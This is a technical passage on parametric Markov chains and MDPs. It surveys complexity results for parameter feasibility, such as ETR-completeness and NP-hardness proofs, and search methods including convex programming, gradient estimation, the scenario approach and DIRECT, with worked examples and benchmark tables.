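The models nrp, refuel and maze2 come from planning problems in which a controller sees only part of the state, and the parameters describe the controller's random decisions. The table's result for refuel is for parameters between 0.000001 and 0.999999. When the region included 0 and 1, the program ran out of memory both with and without the transformation.

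The transformation usually reduced the number of boxes and raised it only slightly in a few cases, but fewer boxes did not always save time. For the NAND model, the transformation produced such large polynomials that bounding them took longer than checking a thousand times as many boxes. On a larger NAND model with 250,403 states, the program finished in about a minute without the transformation but timed out with it.

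The result for nrp shows that lifting can handle 100 parameters, but only because the transformation removes nearly all the conflicts between copies in that model. In *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026) still put the practical limit of such methods at dozens of parameters in most cases. Even four parameters can be too many if the bound must be very tight. For the retransmission model in the table, the program proved a bound within 0.01 of the best value in 13 seconds, using 67,669 boxes. With a margin of 0.00001, it ran out of memory.

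## The computational complexity of finding parameter values

Every method described so far fails on some models, and this is probably unavoidable. In general, deciding whether a suitable parameter value exists is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many unknowns has a root. Winkler and colleagues proved this in 2019, and Junges and colleagues extended the results in 2020.

### Between NP and PSPACE

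A problem belongs to the class NP if every positive answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a logical formula with true-or-false variables is satisfiable if some assignment makes it true, and that assignment is the proof. The class PSPACE contains NP and consists of every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long this takes.

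The class ETR lies between NP and PSPACE. It contains every problem that we can translate in polynomial time into the question of whether a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) explain both inclusions in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*. ETR contains NP because numbers can stand for truth values, so that "a or not b" becomes "a = 1 or b = 0". PSPACE contains ETR because of an algorithm that John Canny published in 1988.

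A problem is ETR-hard if every problem in ETR translates into it in polynomial time, and ETR-complete if it also belongs to ETR. For example, deciding whether a given number of guards can together see every point of an art gallery is ETR-complete.

Nobody has proved that NP and ETR are different classes, but most researchers think they probably are. The natural proof of a positive answer is a solution, which may be irrational or far too long to write down. Suppose there are 41 unknowns, the first equals 1/2, and each of the others is the square of the one before. The last unknown is then 2^(−2^40), which has over a trillion binary digits. Checking a solution can also be difficult. For instance, the problem of deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers reaches a given whole number is not known to be in NP, even though it has no unknowns.

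### The exact question

For a parametric Markov chain, the feasibility problem is to decide whether there is a parameter value at which the process reaches the target with probability at least 1/2. For a parametric MDP, the value must meet this requirement under at least one scheduler in the angelic version of the problem, and under every scheduler in the demonic version.

The bound can also be "at most", "above" or "below" 1/2, and we can either allow or exclude values that are not graph-preserving.

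We can fix the threshold at 1/2 without loss of generality. For example, to ask whether the die can yield "two" with probability at least 1/8, we add a random step before the first toss. This step starts the die with probability 1/2, jumps to the target with probability 7/16, and fails with probability 1/16. The probability of reaching the target is then at least 1/2 exactly when the probability of "two" is at least 1/8.

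Winkler and colleagues allow only constants and expressions such as p and 1−p as transition probabilities. With arbitrary polynomials, even finding well-defined parameter values can be hard. If a state has a single transition with probability f, the values are well-defined only where f = 1, and deciding whether such values exist is ETR-hard.

Verifying a region means showing that no parameter value in it violates the bound, so it is the complement of finding a value that does. Verifying a non-strict bound therefore requires showing that no value satisfies the opposite strict bound.

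### What the 2020 results say

This table summarises the results of Junges and colleagues. The first two columns of results are for models with any number of parameters.

| Model | "At least" or "at most" | "Above" or "below" | Fixed number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | ETR-complete | NP-hard | in P |
| MDP, scheduler helps | ETR-complete | NP-hard | in NP |
| MDP, scheduler opposes | ETR-complete | ETR-complete | in NP |

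P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. All the problems in the table are in ETR, because we can write them as equations and inequalities much like those we gave the exact solvers. The ETR-completeness results hold even for models without loops.

They also hold whether or not we restrict the search to graph-preserving values. Most tools make this restriction, and it simplifies the algorithms, but it does not put the problem in an easier complexity class. For the bounds "at least" and "above", we can show this by adding two states before the start for each parameter p. The process leaves the first with probability 1−p and the second with probability p, and otherwise stays where it is. If p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the process eventually passes through both. If p is 0 or 1, it stays in one of them forever and never reaches the target. A method that allows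 0 and 1 could therefore also solve the problem that excludes them.

### From a polynomial to a Markov chain

The hardness proof for non-strict bounds starts from an ETR-hard problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial of degree 4 that is never negative equals 0 for some values of its variables between 0 and 1. We can put the question of whether several polynomials have a common root into this form by adding up their squares. For example, 2p² − 1 has a root between 0 and 1 exactly when its square, 4p⁴ − 4p² + 1, is at most 0 for some p in that range.

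We now need a Markov chain whose reachability probability follows this polynomial. The obstacle is the term −4p², since a chain cannot have branches with negative probabilities. The construction, which goes back to an idea by Ventsislav Chonev, has four steps:

1. Rewrite the negative term using −p² = p(1−p) + (1−p) − 1. The polynomial becomes 4p⁴ + 4p(1−p) + 4(1−p) − 3.
2. Move the constant to the other side. The condition is now 4p⁴ + 4p(1−p) + 4(1−p) ≤ 3.
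3. Divide by 12, the sum of the coefficients, to get (1/3)p⁴ + (1/3)p(1−p) + (1/3)(1−p) ≤ 1/4.
4. Build a chain that picks one of three branches with probability 1/3 each and then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p. The first branch leads to the target after four heads in a row, the second after heads and then tails, and the third after one tails. Any other result leads to failure.

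This chain reaches the target with probability (p⁴ − p² + 1)/3, which equals 1/3 at p = 0 and p = 1 and has its minimum, 1/4, at p = 1/√2. The requirement "at most 1/4" can therefore be met, but only at this irrational value, so testing rational values will never find a solution. For example, p = 0.7 gives about 0.25003, which is slightly too high.

The same steps work for any polynomial. A negative term with d factors becomes d positive terms and a constant, because

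−x_1x_2…x_d = (1−x_1)x_2…x_d + (1−x_2)x_3…x_d + … + (1−x_d) − 1.

The number of branches is therefore at most about d times the number of terms in the polynomial, and each branch has at most d tosses. Because the chain is only polynomially larger than the polynomial, a fast method for feasibility would give a fast method for every problem in ETR. For an "at least" requirement, we apply the construction to the polynomial with all its signs reversed.

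An opposing scheduler lets us combine several such chains. The scheduler chooses one at the start, and the requirement must hold for every choice, so all the corresponding inequalities must hold at the same parameter values. Deciding whether several strict inequalities have a common solution is ETR-hard, so Junges and colleagues use this construction for the bounds "above" and "below".

### Strict bounds

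For Markov chains with strict bounds, Junges and colleagues prove NP-hardness by encoding the satisfiability of logical formulas. Each formula consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c", all of which must be true. Each variable gets a coin with its own parameter. The process first tosses every coin twice and fails if the two tosses of any coin differ. It passes this stage with probability 1 only if each coin always lands on one particular side, which represents "true" or "false" for its variable.

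The process then either reaches the target or picks one of the m clauses to test, each with probability 1/(m+1). Further parameters determine which part of the clause it tests. For example, the test of "not b" succeeds if b's coin shows tails. If the test succeeds, the process repeats some of the earlier tosses and then picks again.

If the formula is satisfiable, suitable parameter values make the process reach the target with probability 1. Otherwise, whatever the values, some clause fails at least half the time it comes up, and the probability of reaching the target is at most 2/3. Deciding whether the probability can exceed 2/3 is therefore at least as hard as deciding satisfiability.

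This gap between 2/3 and 1 makes even a rough approximation of the highest probability hard to compute, because an estimate with an error below 1/6 would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

The same chain shows that if parameters may be 0 or 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether the process can reach the target with probability 1. The problem is also in NP, because it is enough to guess whether each parameter is 0, 1 or something in between. It becomes easy with graph-preserving values, because the answer then depends only on the graph and we can set every parameter to 1/2 and check.

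Junges and colleagues left open whether feasibility with strict bounds is also ETR-hard for Markov chains. A short argument shows that it is. Schaefer and Štefankovič (2022), in *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals*, recall that formulas containing only strict inequalities are as hard as all of ETR. As noted above, this includes the question of whether several inequalities f_1 > 0, …, f_m > 0 have a common solution. We can merge them into one by adding new unknowns s_1, …, s_m:

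(s_1²f_1 − 1)² + … + (s_m²f_m − 1)² < 1.

If this inequality holds, every square is less than 1, so every s_i²f_i is positive, and so is every f_i. Conversely, if all the f_i are positive, setting s_i = 1/√f_i makes every square 0.

These unknowns can be any real numbers, but parameters must lie between 0 and 1. We therefore move everything to one side of the inequality and multiply each term by a power of another unknown t, chosen so that all terms have the same even degree. Multiplying all the unknowns by the same positive factor now leaves the sign unchanged, so we can shrink any solution until every unknown lies between −1 and 1. (If t is 0, we can change it slightly without violating a strict inequality.) We then replace each unknown with 2p − 1, using a separate parameter p for each, so that the parameters lie between 0 and 1. The four steps above turn the result into a Markov chain.

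Feasibility is therefore ETR-complete for all four kinds of bound. Verifying a non-strict bound for a whole region is equally hard.

### A fixed number of parameters

For a Markov chain with a fixed number of parameters, feasibility is in P. We can compute the solution function in polynomial time by fraction-free elimination and then decide a single inequality in a fixed number of unknowns, which also takes polynomial time.

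The number of parameters still appears in the exponent. Baier and colleagues cite a running-time bound of ℓ^(k+1) · d^O(k) for ℓ constraints of degree at most d in k unknowns. For a degree of 100, d^k is 10,000 with two parameters but 10^20 with ten. A running time that is polynomial for a fixed number of parameters is therefore encouraging only when that number is very small.

For a parametric MDP with a fixed number of parameters, the problem is in NP. The proof of a positive answer is a scheduler rather than a parameter value, because a scheduler is a finite list of actions and always short, whereas the value may be irrational. If the scheduler is chosen to meet the requirement, we guess one that works and check the resulting Markov chain in polynomial time. If it is chosen to violate the requirement, we guess the scheduler that is worst at the value we are looking for. We then check that,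 at some value, no other scheduler does worse and this one still meets the requirement. This check uses the same inequalities that Hahn, Han and Zhang use to test whether a scheduler is optimal.

It was still unknown in 2020 whether the problem is also in P, even for MDPs with a single parameter. Jansen and colleagues listed the case of a fixed number of parameters as open in 2022. The answer may depend on how many schedulers are optimal somewhere in the parameter space. In the known examples that need exponentially many schedulers, the number of parameters grows too. Winkler and colleagues show that if a polynomial number of schedulers were always enough for a fixed number of parameters, negative answers would also have short proofs, so the problem would probably not be NP-complete.

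If the number of parameters is not fixed, the parameter values can take extremely many digits to write. Winkler and colleagues prove this using games in which two players choose their moves at the same time. The parameters describe how one player randomises, and the scheduler chooses the opponent's moves. In some of these models, even a fraction close to the optimal value needs exponentially many binary digits.

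### Requirements inside requirements

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express more complicated requirements, such as those that nest one requirement on a probability inside another. For example, a PCTL formula can require that, with probability at least 0.9, the system reaches a state from which a repair succeeds with probability at least 0.8.

Feasibility for a fixed number of parameters stays in P even if we combine several requirements on probabilities and expected costs using "and", "or" and "not", as long as the requirements aren't nested. Baier and colleagues proved in 2017 that nesting makes the problem NP-complete for a Markov chain with just one parameter.

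Their proof uses the binary digits of p as truth values. For example, p = 0.625 is 0.101 in binary, which represents "true, false, true". The first digit is 1 if p is at least 1/2. The second is 1 if p is at least 1/4 when the first digit is 0, or at least 3/4 when the first digit is 1. The test for each digit depends on the earlier digits, and nested formulas can express this dependence. A single parameter can therefore encode truth values for any number of logical variables.

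We can show that the problem is in NP by guessing which states satisfy each part of the formula and then checking whether some parameter value fits the guess. The same approach gives a PSPACE algorithm for any number of parameters. Baier and colleagues proved only that this case is NP-hard, but the later results imply that it is ETR-hard, because a single reachability requirement is already a PCTL formula.

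### Short functions can be hard too

Feasibility can be hard even when the solution function is small. The function can have exponentially many terms, and storing it as an arithmetic circuit avoids that growth, but in the worst case this does not make feasibility any easier. In the hardness proof for non-strict bounds, the function is a polynomial of degree 4 with polynomially many terms when written out in full. An algorithm that could quickly decide from any such function whether there are parameter values that satisfy the bound could also quickly solve every problem in ETR, and therefore every problem in NP.

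Conversely, an easy problem can have a huge function. The function for the row of 30 relays from an earlier section has over a billion terms, but the best values are obvious, because a 1 is certain to arrive if every relay always passes it on correctly. More generally, if every parameter occurs at only one state and may take any value from 0 to 1, choosing the parameters amounts to choosing actions in an ordinary MDP, so we can find the highest and lowest probabilities in polynomial time. The hardness proofs all rely on parameters that occur at several states, which also make the bounds from parameter lifting loose.

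### Hard problems and typical models

These results concern the worst case and are a poor guide to how hard a particular model is to analyse. The chains in the proofs can encode arbitrary systems of polynomial inequalities, whereas a model of a protocol or circuit usually repeats the same few components and has only a few parameters. Jansen and colleagues report that some current methods can analyse models with millions of states and thousands of parameters.

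An efficient algorithm in theory is no guarantee of success either, as the timeouts on Herman's protocol with its single parameter show.

The hardness results apply only to finding a parameter value. Checking a given value takes polynomial time if it has a reasonable number of digits, so a search that often guesses well can be useful even if it sometimes fails and can never prove that no solution exists.

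## Searching for good parameter values by optimisation and sampling

Often it is enough to find one good parameter value, without mapping all of them. Salmani and Katoen give the example of a farmer who tests a cow for pregnancy with a urine test and a blood test. If both are negative, the cow is still pregnant with a probability of about 0.45, and the farmer wants to lower this to at most 0.2. A urine test that misses 11% of pregnancies instead of 36% would be enough, as would a blood test that misses 8% instead of 27%.

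A guess at the parameter values is easy to check, so a search can use rough approximations and random guesses without wrongly reporting success, as long as it checks its final candidate.

However, a failed search does not prove that no good value exists. For example, the chain from an earlier section reaches the target with probability p + (1−p)². If p lies between 0.3 and 0.9 and the probability must be at least 0.85, then p = 0.9 is a solution, with probability 0.91. But a search that starts at p = 0.4 and moves only in the direction that increases the probability stops at p = 0.3 with 0.79, because the probability falls until p = 0.5 and then rises. Restarting from other points helps, but only a method that covers the whole region, such as parameter lifting, can prove that there is no good value.

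### Why some models have hundreds of parameters

Many of the largest parametric models come from partially observable MDPs, where the controller receives only an observation, such as a sensor reading, that several states can share.

Suppose a robot has to reach the middle of a three-cell corridor and starts at the left or right end with probability 1/2 each. It cannot sense which end it is at, and if it drives into a wall, it stays where it is. If it always goes right, it never reaches the middle from the right end. If it instead goes right with probability p and left otherwise in each step, it needs 1/p steps on average from the left end and 1/(1−p) from the right. The overall average is 1/(2p(1−p)), which is lowest at p = 1/2, where it is 2. The controller's probability of going right is thus a parameter, and the best such controller is found by searching for the best value of p.

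A controller with memory can do better by going right first and then left, which takes 1.5 steps on average. We describe such controllers by giving them a fixed number of memory values. For each combination of a memory value and an observation, the controller picks an action and a new memory value at random, and the probabilities of these picks are the parameters. With 10 observations, 4 actions and 3 memory values, there are 30 combinations. Each combination has 12 possible picks, whose probabilities add up to 1, so it needs 11 parameters, for a total of 330.

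States with the same observation share the same parameter, which creates the kind of dependence that makes parameter synthesis hard. But every instantiation is a controller, so we only need to find one good value.

### From products to convex functions

In 2018, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, in *Synthesis in pMDPs*, presented a search method for models with thousands of parameters. It starts from the inequalities that exact solvers use. If the probability of reaching the target must be at most λ under every scheduler, each action a in each state s gives the condition

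x_s ≥ Σ P(s,a,s') · x_s'.

The unknowns are the parameters and each state's reachability probability, and the aim is to minimise this probability for the start state. If the transition probabilities are linear in the parameters, the only non-linear terms are products of a parameter and a reachability probability, so the problem is a quadratically constrained program.

Such a program would be easy to solve if its set of solutions were convex, meaning that the line segment between any two solutions contains only solutions. Constraints that contain products of variables can make the set non-convex. For example, the condition x ≥ yz holds at (x, y, z) = (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but it fails halfway between them, at (0, 1/2, 1/2), because yz is 1/4 and x is 0.

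The convex-concave procedure gets around this by splitting each product into two parts:

yz = ½(y+z)² − ½(y²+z²).

The first part is convex and can stay. The second part is replaced by its tangent at the current point (ŷ, ẑ), which gives

½(y+z)² − ŷy − ẑz + ½(ŷ²+ẑ²).

This expression exceeds yz by exactly ½(y−ŷ)² + ½(z−ẑ)². It is therefore accurate near the current point and never too small, so every solution of the new conditions also satisfies the original ones. The whole search works as follows:

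1. Start at the centre of the parameter space.
2. Build the convex program around the current point. Its conditions are stricter than the original ones and may have no solution, so allow violations but add a penalty for them to the quantity being minimised.
3. Solve the program and insert the resulting parameter values into the model.
4. Analyse this ordinary MDP with a model checker. If it meets the requirement, stop.
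5. Otherwise, take the new parameter values and the model checker's state probabilities as the current point, raise the penalty and return to step 2.

For the chain with probability p + (1−p)², the conditions are x0 ≥ 1 − p + p·x1 and x1 ≥ p. Suppose the probability must be at most 0.76 and we start at p = 0.8, where it is 0.84. The first convex program gives p = 0.65, where the true probability is 0.7725. The second gives p = 0.575, where it is 0.7556, which meets the limit. But the convex program only guarantees that the probability is at most 0.7613 at this point, so without the model checker the search would have needed another round.

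The model checker matters more in larger models, because small violations at many states can add up to a large error at the start state. The search can then settle on a point where the penalties are small but the true probability is far too high. Step 5 prevents this by making the state probabilities match the parameters again.

### Linear programs with a trust region

*Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper by the same group, adds a variant that replaces the whole product yz with its tangent, ŷẑ + ŷ(z−ẑ) + ẑ(y−ŷ). This gives a linear program, which is usually faster to solve. But the tangent can be smaller than the product, so a solution may violate the original conditions.

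In the example, the linear program at p = 0.8 approximates the probability as 0.36 + 0.6p. Minimising this would move p to its smallest possible value, where the predicted probability is about 0.36 but the true probability is close to 1. The method therefore restricts each step to a trust region, in which no transition or state probability may change by more than a given factor. With a factor of 1.5, 1−p can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.3, so the step ends at p = 0.7, where the true probability is 0.79. If the model checker confirms an improvement, as it does here, the method accepts the step and enlarges the region. Otherwise, it shrinks the region and tries again.

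Both variants search for local optima, so neither is certain to find the best value. Cubuktepe and colleagues know of no result on how fast the convex-concave procedure converges on this problem.

### Models, parameter counts and times

In their 2018 experiments, Cubuktepe and colleagues compared their method with the solver Z3 and with particle swarm optimisation. Particle swarm optimisation moves many candidate values through the parameter space towards the best values found so far. It uses the model only to evaluate candidates, so each step is fast, but it may need a great many steps.

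The table shows times in seconds, with limits of 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory. States were counted after merging equivalent ones, and the swarm times are averages over 20 runs.

| Model | States | Parameters | Swarm | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retransmission | 6,146 | 2 | 28 | 33 |
| Zeroconf | 10,003 | 2 | 3 | 57 |
| Grid | 16,941 | 1,290 | 553 | 426 |
| Maze, cost at most 14 | 1,303 | 590 | 219 | 67 |
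| Maze, cost at most 6 | 1,303 | 590 | no result | 422 |
| Network, cost at most 11.5 | 21,746 | 2,420 | 359 | 207 |
| Network, cost at most 10.5 | 21,746 | 2,420 | no result | 210 |
| Larger network | 38,055 | 4,545 | no result | no result |

With two parameters, the swarm is as good or better. With hundreds of parameters, it still meets lenient thresholds but fails on strict ones, since good values are then rare and the best value of one parameter depends on the others. The convex method ran out of memory on the largest network. Z3 solved only two small chains, with 98 and 42 states and two parameters each.

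Without the model checker's results, the convex method timed out on all the maze models, including the one that otherwise takes about a minute. On the network models, it became about five times slower.

The method also has numerical weaknesses. It failed on a version of the consensus protocol with only two parameters because the program mixed very small and very large coefficients. The swarm solved that version in two minutes. On another version, whose good values lie well inside the parameter space, the method took 32 seconds and the swarm took 20 minutes.

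When two Ethernet stations send at the same time, each waits for a random delay before trying again. The standard draws this delay from a uniform distribution. With 26 parameters for the distribution, the convex method took 79 seconds to find a distribution that lowers the expected time until all packets are sent.

The group's first attempt, *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (2017), used geometric programming, another kind of optimisation problem that can be made convex. It could handle only about ten parameters, according to the 2018 paper, and its solutions did not have to hold for every scheduler. By 2021, Cubuktepe and colleagues had reported results for models with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters, including a model of satellite collision avoidance.

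### Following the gradient

Another way to improve a parameter value is to compute the gradient, which consists of the derivatives of the probability with respect to all parameters, and take a small step in that direction. We can do this without the solution function. Differentiating the equations x = Ax + b with respect to a parameter gives

(I−A) ∂x = (∂A)x + ∂b.

This is a second linear system with the same matrix as the first. Gall and colleagues attribute the method to a 2022 paper by Heck and colleagues, who used gradient descent to find randomised controllers for partially observable problems.

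For the die with fair coins, the probabilities of "two" from s0, s1, s3 and s4 are 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The second system gives a derivative of 1/9 with respect to p and −2/9 with respect to q. If we add half of each derivative to the current value of its parameter, we get p ≈ 0.556 and q ≈ 0.389, and the probability of "two" rises from 0.167 to 0.192.

Solving a separate linear system for every parameter is slow when there are thousands of them, but counting visits avoids this. The derivative with respect to a parameter is a sum over the states where it occurs. Each state contributes the expected number of visits to it, times the effect of the parameter on a single visit. With fair coins, the process visits s0 once and s3 and s4 1/3 times each on average. Raising p moves probability towards s1 at s0 and s3, and the probability of reaching "two" from s1 is 1/3. At s4 it moves probability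 away from "two" itself, so the effect per visit is −1. The derivative is therefore 1 · 1/3 + 1/3 · 1/3 − 1/3 · 1 = 1/9. One linear system gives all the visit counts and another gives all the probabilities, however many parameters there are.

The same derivatives are useful for sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the result. For the die, a small error in q changes the result twice as much as an equal error in p, so measuring the second coin accurately is more important. In 2023, Thom Badings and colleagues published a sensitivity analysis method for parametric robust Markov chains, which combine parameters with sets of possible probabilities.

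### Estimating the gradient from simulated runs

Both linear systems require the full transition matrix, which may not fit into memory. Gall and colleagues estimate the gradient from random runs instead. The probability of a path is a product of transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Since the derivative of log f is ∂f/f, we have

∂P(path) = P(path) · (∂log P(step 1) + ∂log P(step 2) + …).

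The derivative of the reachability probability is the sum of these terms over all paths to the target. It equals the expected score of a random run, where the score is the sum in brackets if the run reaches the target and 0 otherwise. To estimate the derivative, we simulate the chain, add up the log-derivatives along each run and average the scores. The simulation needs only the transition probabilities of the states it visits.

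If a single toss reaches the target on heads, which has probability p, the derivative of the log-probability of heads is 1/p. Each run then gives an estimate of 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. The mean of this estimate is 1, which is the derivative of p, and its variance is 1/p − 1. The variance is 1 for a fair coin but 99 for p = 0.01, because on average only one run in a hundred gives a nonzero estimate, and that estimate is 100.

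In the die with fair coins, each head of the first coin adds 2 to the score for p and each tail subtracts 2. The shortest path to "two" has one head and one tail and scores 0, and every detour through s3 adds 2. The average score is 1/9, as before, and the variance is about 0.36. The typical error of an average over N runs is the square root of 0.36/N, or about 0.006 for 10,000 runs. We need 290,000 runs to bring it down to 1% of the derivative.

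Gall and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased (correct on average) if the runs end with probability 1 and certain regularity conditions hold. Cutting off long runs after a fixed number of steps would introduce a bias that is hard to control.

They compared the estimate with the exact gradient on randomly generated chains. With 100,000 runs, the difference was about 5% of the gradient's length. In a test with 100 parameters and up to about 260,000 states, a million runs reduced the difference to 1.3%. On the largest of these chains, a direct solver needed more than 200 seconds to compute the exact gradient, and the sampling method was much faster.

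They also optimised 100 chains with 5,000 states and 100 parameters each, allowing 100 seconds per chain. The sampling method improved the expected reward far more than the exact methods, which completed only a few steps in that time. Sampling 10 or 100 runs per step gave the fastest progress at first, but larger samples eventually got closer to the best value.

These results may overstate the method's advantage. The chains were synthetic, and the measured times exclude the exact evaluation of the reward after each step. If the exact solvers handled each parameter separately, counting visits would also narrow the gap. The method's performance also depends on the model. When the bounded retransmission protocol fails with probability 0.000423, only about one run in 2,400 contributes to the estimate. Longer runs also take more time to simulate. If the model is too large for a model checker,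 we can only estimate whether the final parameter value meets the requirement.

### What a random sample can guarantee

The scenario approach uses random sampling to bound how much of a parameter region fails the requirement. We choose a probability distribution over the region, draw N parameter values independently, and analyse the model at each one. If more than a share ε of the region, measured by this distribution, failed the requirement, the chance that all N values would pass would be less than (1−ε)^N. For ε = 0.05 and N = 59, this is below 5%. So if all 59 values pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the region meets the requirement.

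This guarantee involves two probabilities. The first, ε, is a share of the parameter values, measured by the distribution from which we drew them. The second is the confidence, usually written 1−η, which accounts for the chance that the sample is misleading. We can make η very small with few samples, since 449 successes are enough for η = 10^−10 at the same ε. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states or parameters.

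Badings and colleagues applied the scenario approach to parametric MDPs in 2022. According to Chi and colleagues, the method samples parameter values and compares the result at each one with a target to find out how likely a random value is to meet a requirement. The scheduler may differ from value to value, so the method also works in regions where the best scheduler changes.

The guarantee does not cover every value in the region. Chi and colleagues consider a version of the cloud service in which p lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and q between 0.2 and 0.8. In a sample of 200 values, the highest probability of recovery was 0.856, but the true maximum is 0.859, at the corner p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. Sampling would have certified the region for an upper limit of 0.858, which the corner exceeds. The part that fails can also be larger than a corner, such as all values for which one parameter is in the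 top 5% of its range.

### Fitting a polynomial

Chi and colleagues also use samples to approximate the reachability probability by a simple polynomial. They fix the degree and choose the coefficients that minimise λ, the largest error at the sampled parameter values. The polynomial's value at each sample is linear in its coefficients, so this is a linear program. The result is probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that, with confidence 1−η, the polynomial is within λ of the true probability on all but a share ε of the region.

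For a polynomial with c coefficients, it is enough to take at least (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + c + 1) samples. With ε = η = 0.05, this gives:

| Polynomial | 2 parameters | 100 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 200 | 200 |
| Linear | 280 | 4,200 |
| Quadratic | 400 | 206,200 |

The general formula is conservative, as the count of 59 above shows. For the cloud service, the linear approximation of the highest recovery probability is −0.323 + 0.912p + 0.352q, with a margin of λ = 0.082. At p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, it gives 0.456, while the true value is 0.397. A quadratic polynomial roughly halves the margin. Another sample gives slightly different coefficients and a different λ, but each result has its own guarantee.

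If the model is too large for a model checker, or if we can run it but not inspect it, simulations can estimate the probability at each sampled value. The errors then add up, and in one test on the cloud service the margin rose from 0.040 to 0.076.

### Dividing rectangles

To find the best parameter value, Chi and colleagues use an algorithm called DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles"). It evaluates the model at the centre of the region, cuts the region into three along its longest side and evaluates the two new centres. For the cloud service, the first centre gives a recovery probability of 0.324, and the new ones give 0.167 and 0.565. The algorithm then continues with every box that could contain the best value under some assumption about how steeply the function can rise. These are small boxes with good centres and large boxes that have barely been explored. The algorithm needs no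 derivatives, so it can handle the kinks where the best scheduler changes.

If the function never changes by more than L per unit of distance, the best value found is worse than the true optimum by at most L times the largest distance from a box's centre to its corner. Without a proven L, there is no guarantee. Running DIRECT on the fitted polynomial is faster. It adds at most 2λ to the error, provided the polynomial is accurate at both the true optimum and the point found. The PAC guarantee does not ensure this, because the optimum is not a random point and may lie in the share ε that the guarantee leaves out.

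Chi and colleagues tested eight variants of DIRECT on their 2,997 benchmarks, with limits of ten minutes and 15 GB. The best variant finished 1,516 of them, while the scenario approach, using a constant instead of a polynomial, finished 1,979. On the 1,339 benchmarks that both standard DIRECT and the scenario approach finished, DIRECT found the better value in 1,127 and the worse one in 59, but the difference was rarely larger than λ.

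DIRECT is unlikely to work well with hundreds of parameters, because here too the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they need from the model and in what their answers guarantee.

| Method | Needs | Guarantee | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | Model checker | A value that passes the check is correct | Up to 2,420 parameters in the 2018 tests |
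| Convex or linear programs | Model checker and optimisation solver | A value that passes the check is correct | Tens of thousands of parameters |
| Exact gradient | Full transition matrix | Exact direction of improvement, but possibly only a local optimum | Slow at 260,000 states with 100 parameters |
| Sampled gradient | Simulator and derivatives of single steps | Direction correct on average | Depends on the length of runs, not directly on the number of states |
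| Scenario approach | Distribution over parameters and model checker | Holds for all but a share ε, with confidence 1−η | Sample size independent of the number of parameters |
| Fitted polynomial | As above, plus a linear program | Within λ for all but a share ε, with confidence 1−η | Few parameters, unless the degree is 0 or 1 |
| DIRECT | Model checker | Bounded error if the function's steepness is known | Few parameters |

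## Continuous time and infinitely many states: where the answer is not rational

The solution function is guaranteed to be rational only if the model has finitely many states and the requirement sets no deadline in continuous time. Otherwise, the exact answer can contain square roots, trigonometric functions or exponentials, and eliminating states one by one will not produce it.

### A walk on the whole numbers

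Suppose a process starts at level 1 and stops if it reaches level 0. In each step it goes down one level with probability 1−p and up two levels with probability p. Let x be the probability that it ever drops from its current level to the next one down. The moves are the same everywhere, so x is the same at every level, a fact that *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (2015) also uses for programs with a counter. The process either drops at once or goes up two levels and then has to drop three times, so

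x = (1−p) + p·x³.

One solution is always x = 1. Dividing by x−1 leaves px² + px − (1−p) = 0, which has the positive solution

x = (−1 + √(4/p − 3))/2.

The true probability is the smaller of the two solutions. We can see this by starting with x = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. For p = 1/2 this gives 0, 0.5, 0.5625, 0.589, … These values rise towards the true probability and can never pass the smallest solution.

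The level changes by 3p − 1 per step on average. If p is at most 1/3, the process does not drift upwards, and x is 1. Above 1/3 the formula with the square root applies, and at p = 1/2 it gives (√5−1)/2, or about 0.618. The formula is not a rational function of p, because the expression under the root, (4−3p)/p, is not the square of a rational function.

If we cut the walk off at a maximum level and count higher jumps as failures, the chain is finite and its function is rational again. With three levels the function is (1−p)/(1−p(1−p)²), which is 0.571 at p = 1/2. With ten levels the value at p = 1/2 is 0.616. The degree keeps growing as we add levels, and the limit of these rational functions is not rational.

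An infinite chain can still have simple answers. If the process goes up one level instead of two, x is (1−p)/p for p above 1/2. In the original walk, the expected number T of steps to drop one level satisfies T = 1 + 3pT, so T = 1/(1−3p) for p below 1/3. Some requirements on x are also easy to decide, because solving the equation for p gives p = 1/(1+x+x²). For example, x is at most 1/2 exactly when p is at least 4/7.

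### Solving the equation without a formula

Recursive programs lead to the same kind of equation. Olmedo, Kaminski and colleagues consider a program that stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise calls itself three times (*Reasoning about Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, 2016). The number of unfinished calls goes down by one or up by two, like the level of the walk, so the program terminates with probability about 0.618.

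With several kinds of calls, the termination probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution of a system of polynomial equations. *Upper bounds for Newton's method on monotone polynomial systems* (2013) notes that this solution is generally irrational even if all the numbers in the model are rational. Programs therefore approximate it. For models with a single counter, such as the walk, *Efficient Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with an Unbounded Counter* (2011) shows that we can make the relative error as small as we like in polynomial time. *Computing Least Fixed Points of Probabilistic Systems of Polynomials* (Esparza, Gaiser and Kiefer, 2009) gives a fast test for whether all the probabilities are 1, and an algorithm that computes reliable lower and upper bounds despite rounding. All these methods need a fixed value of p.

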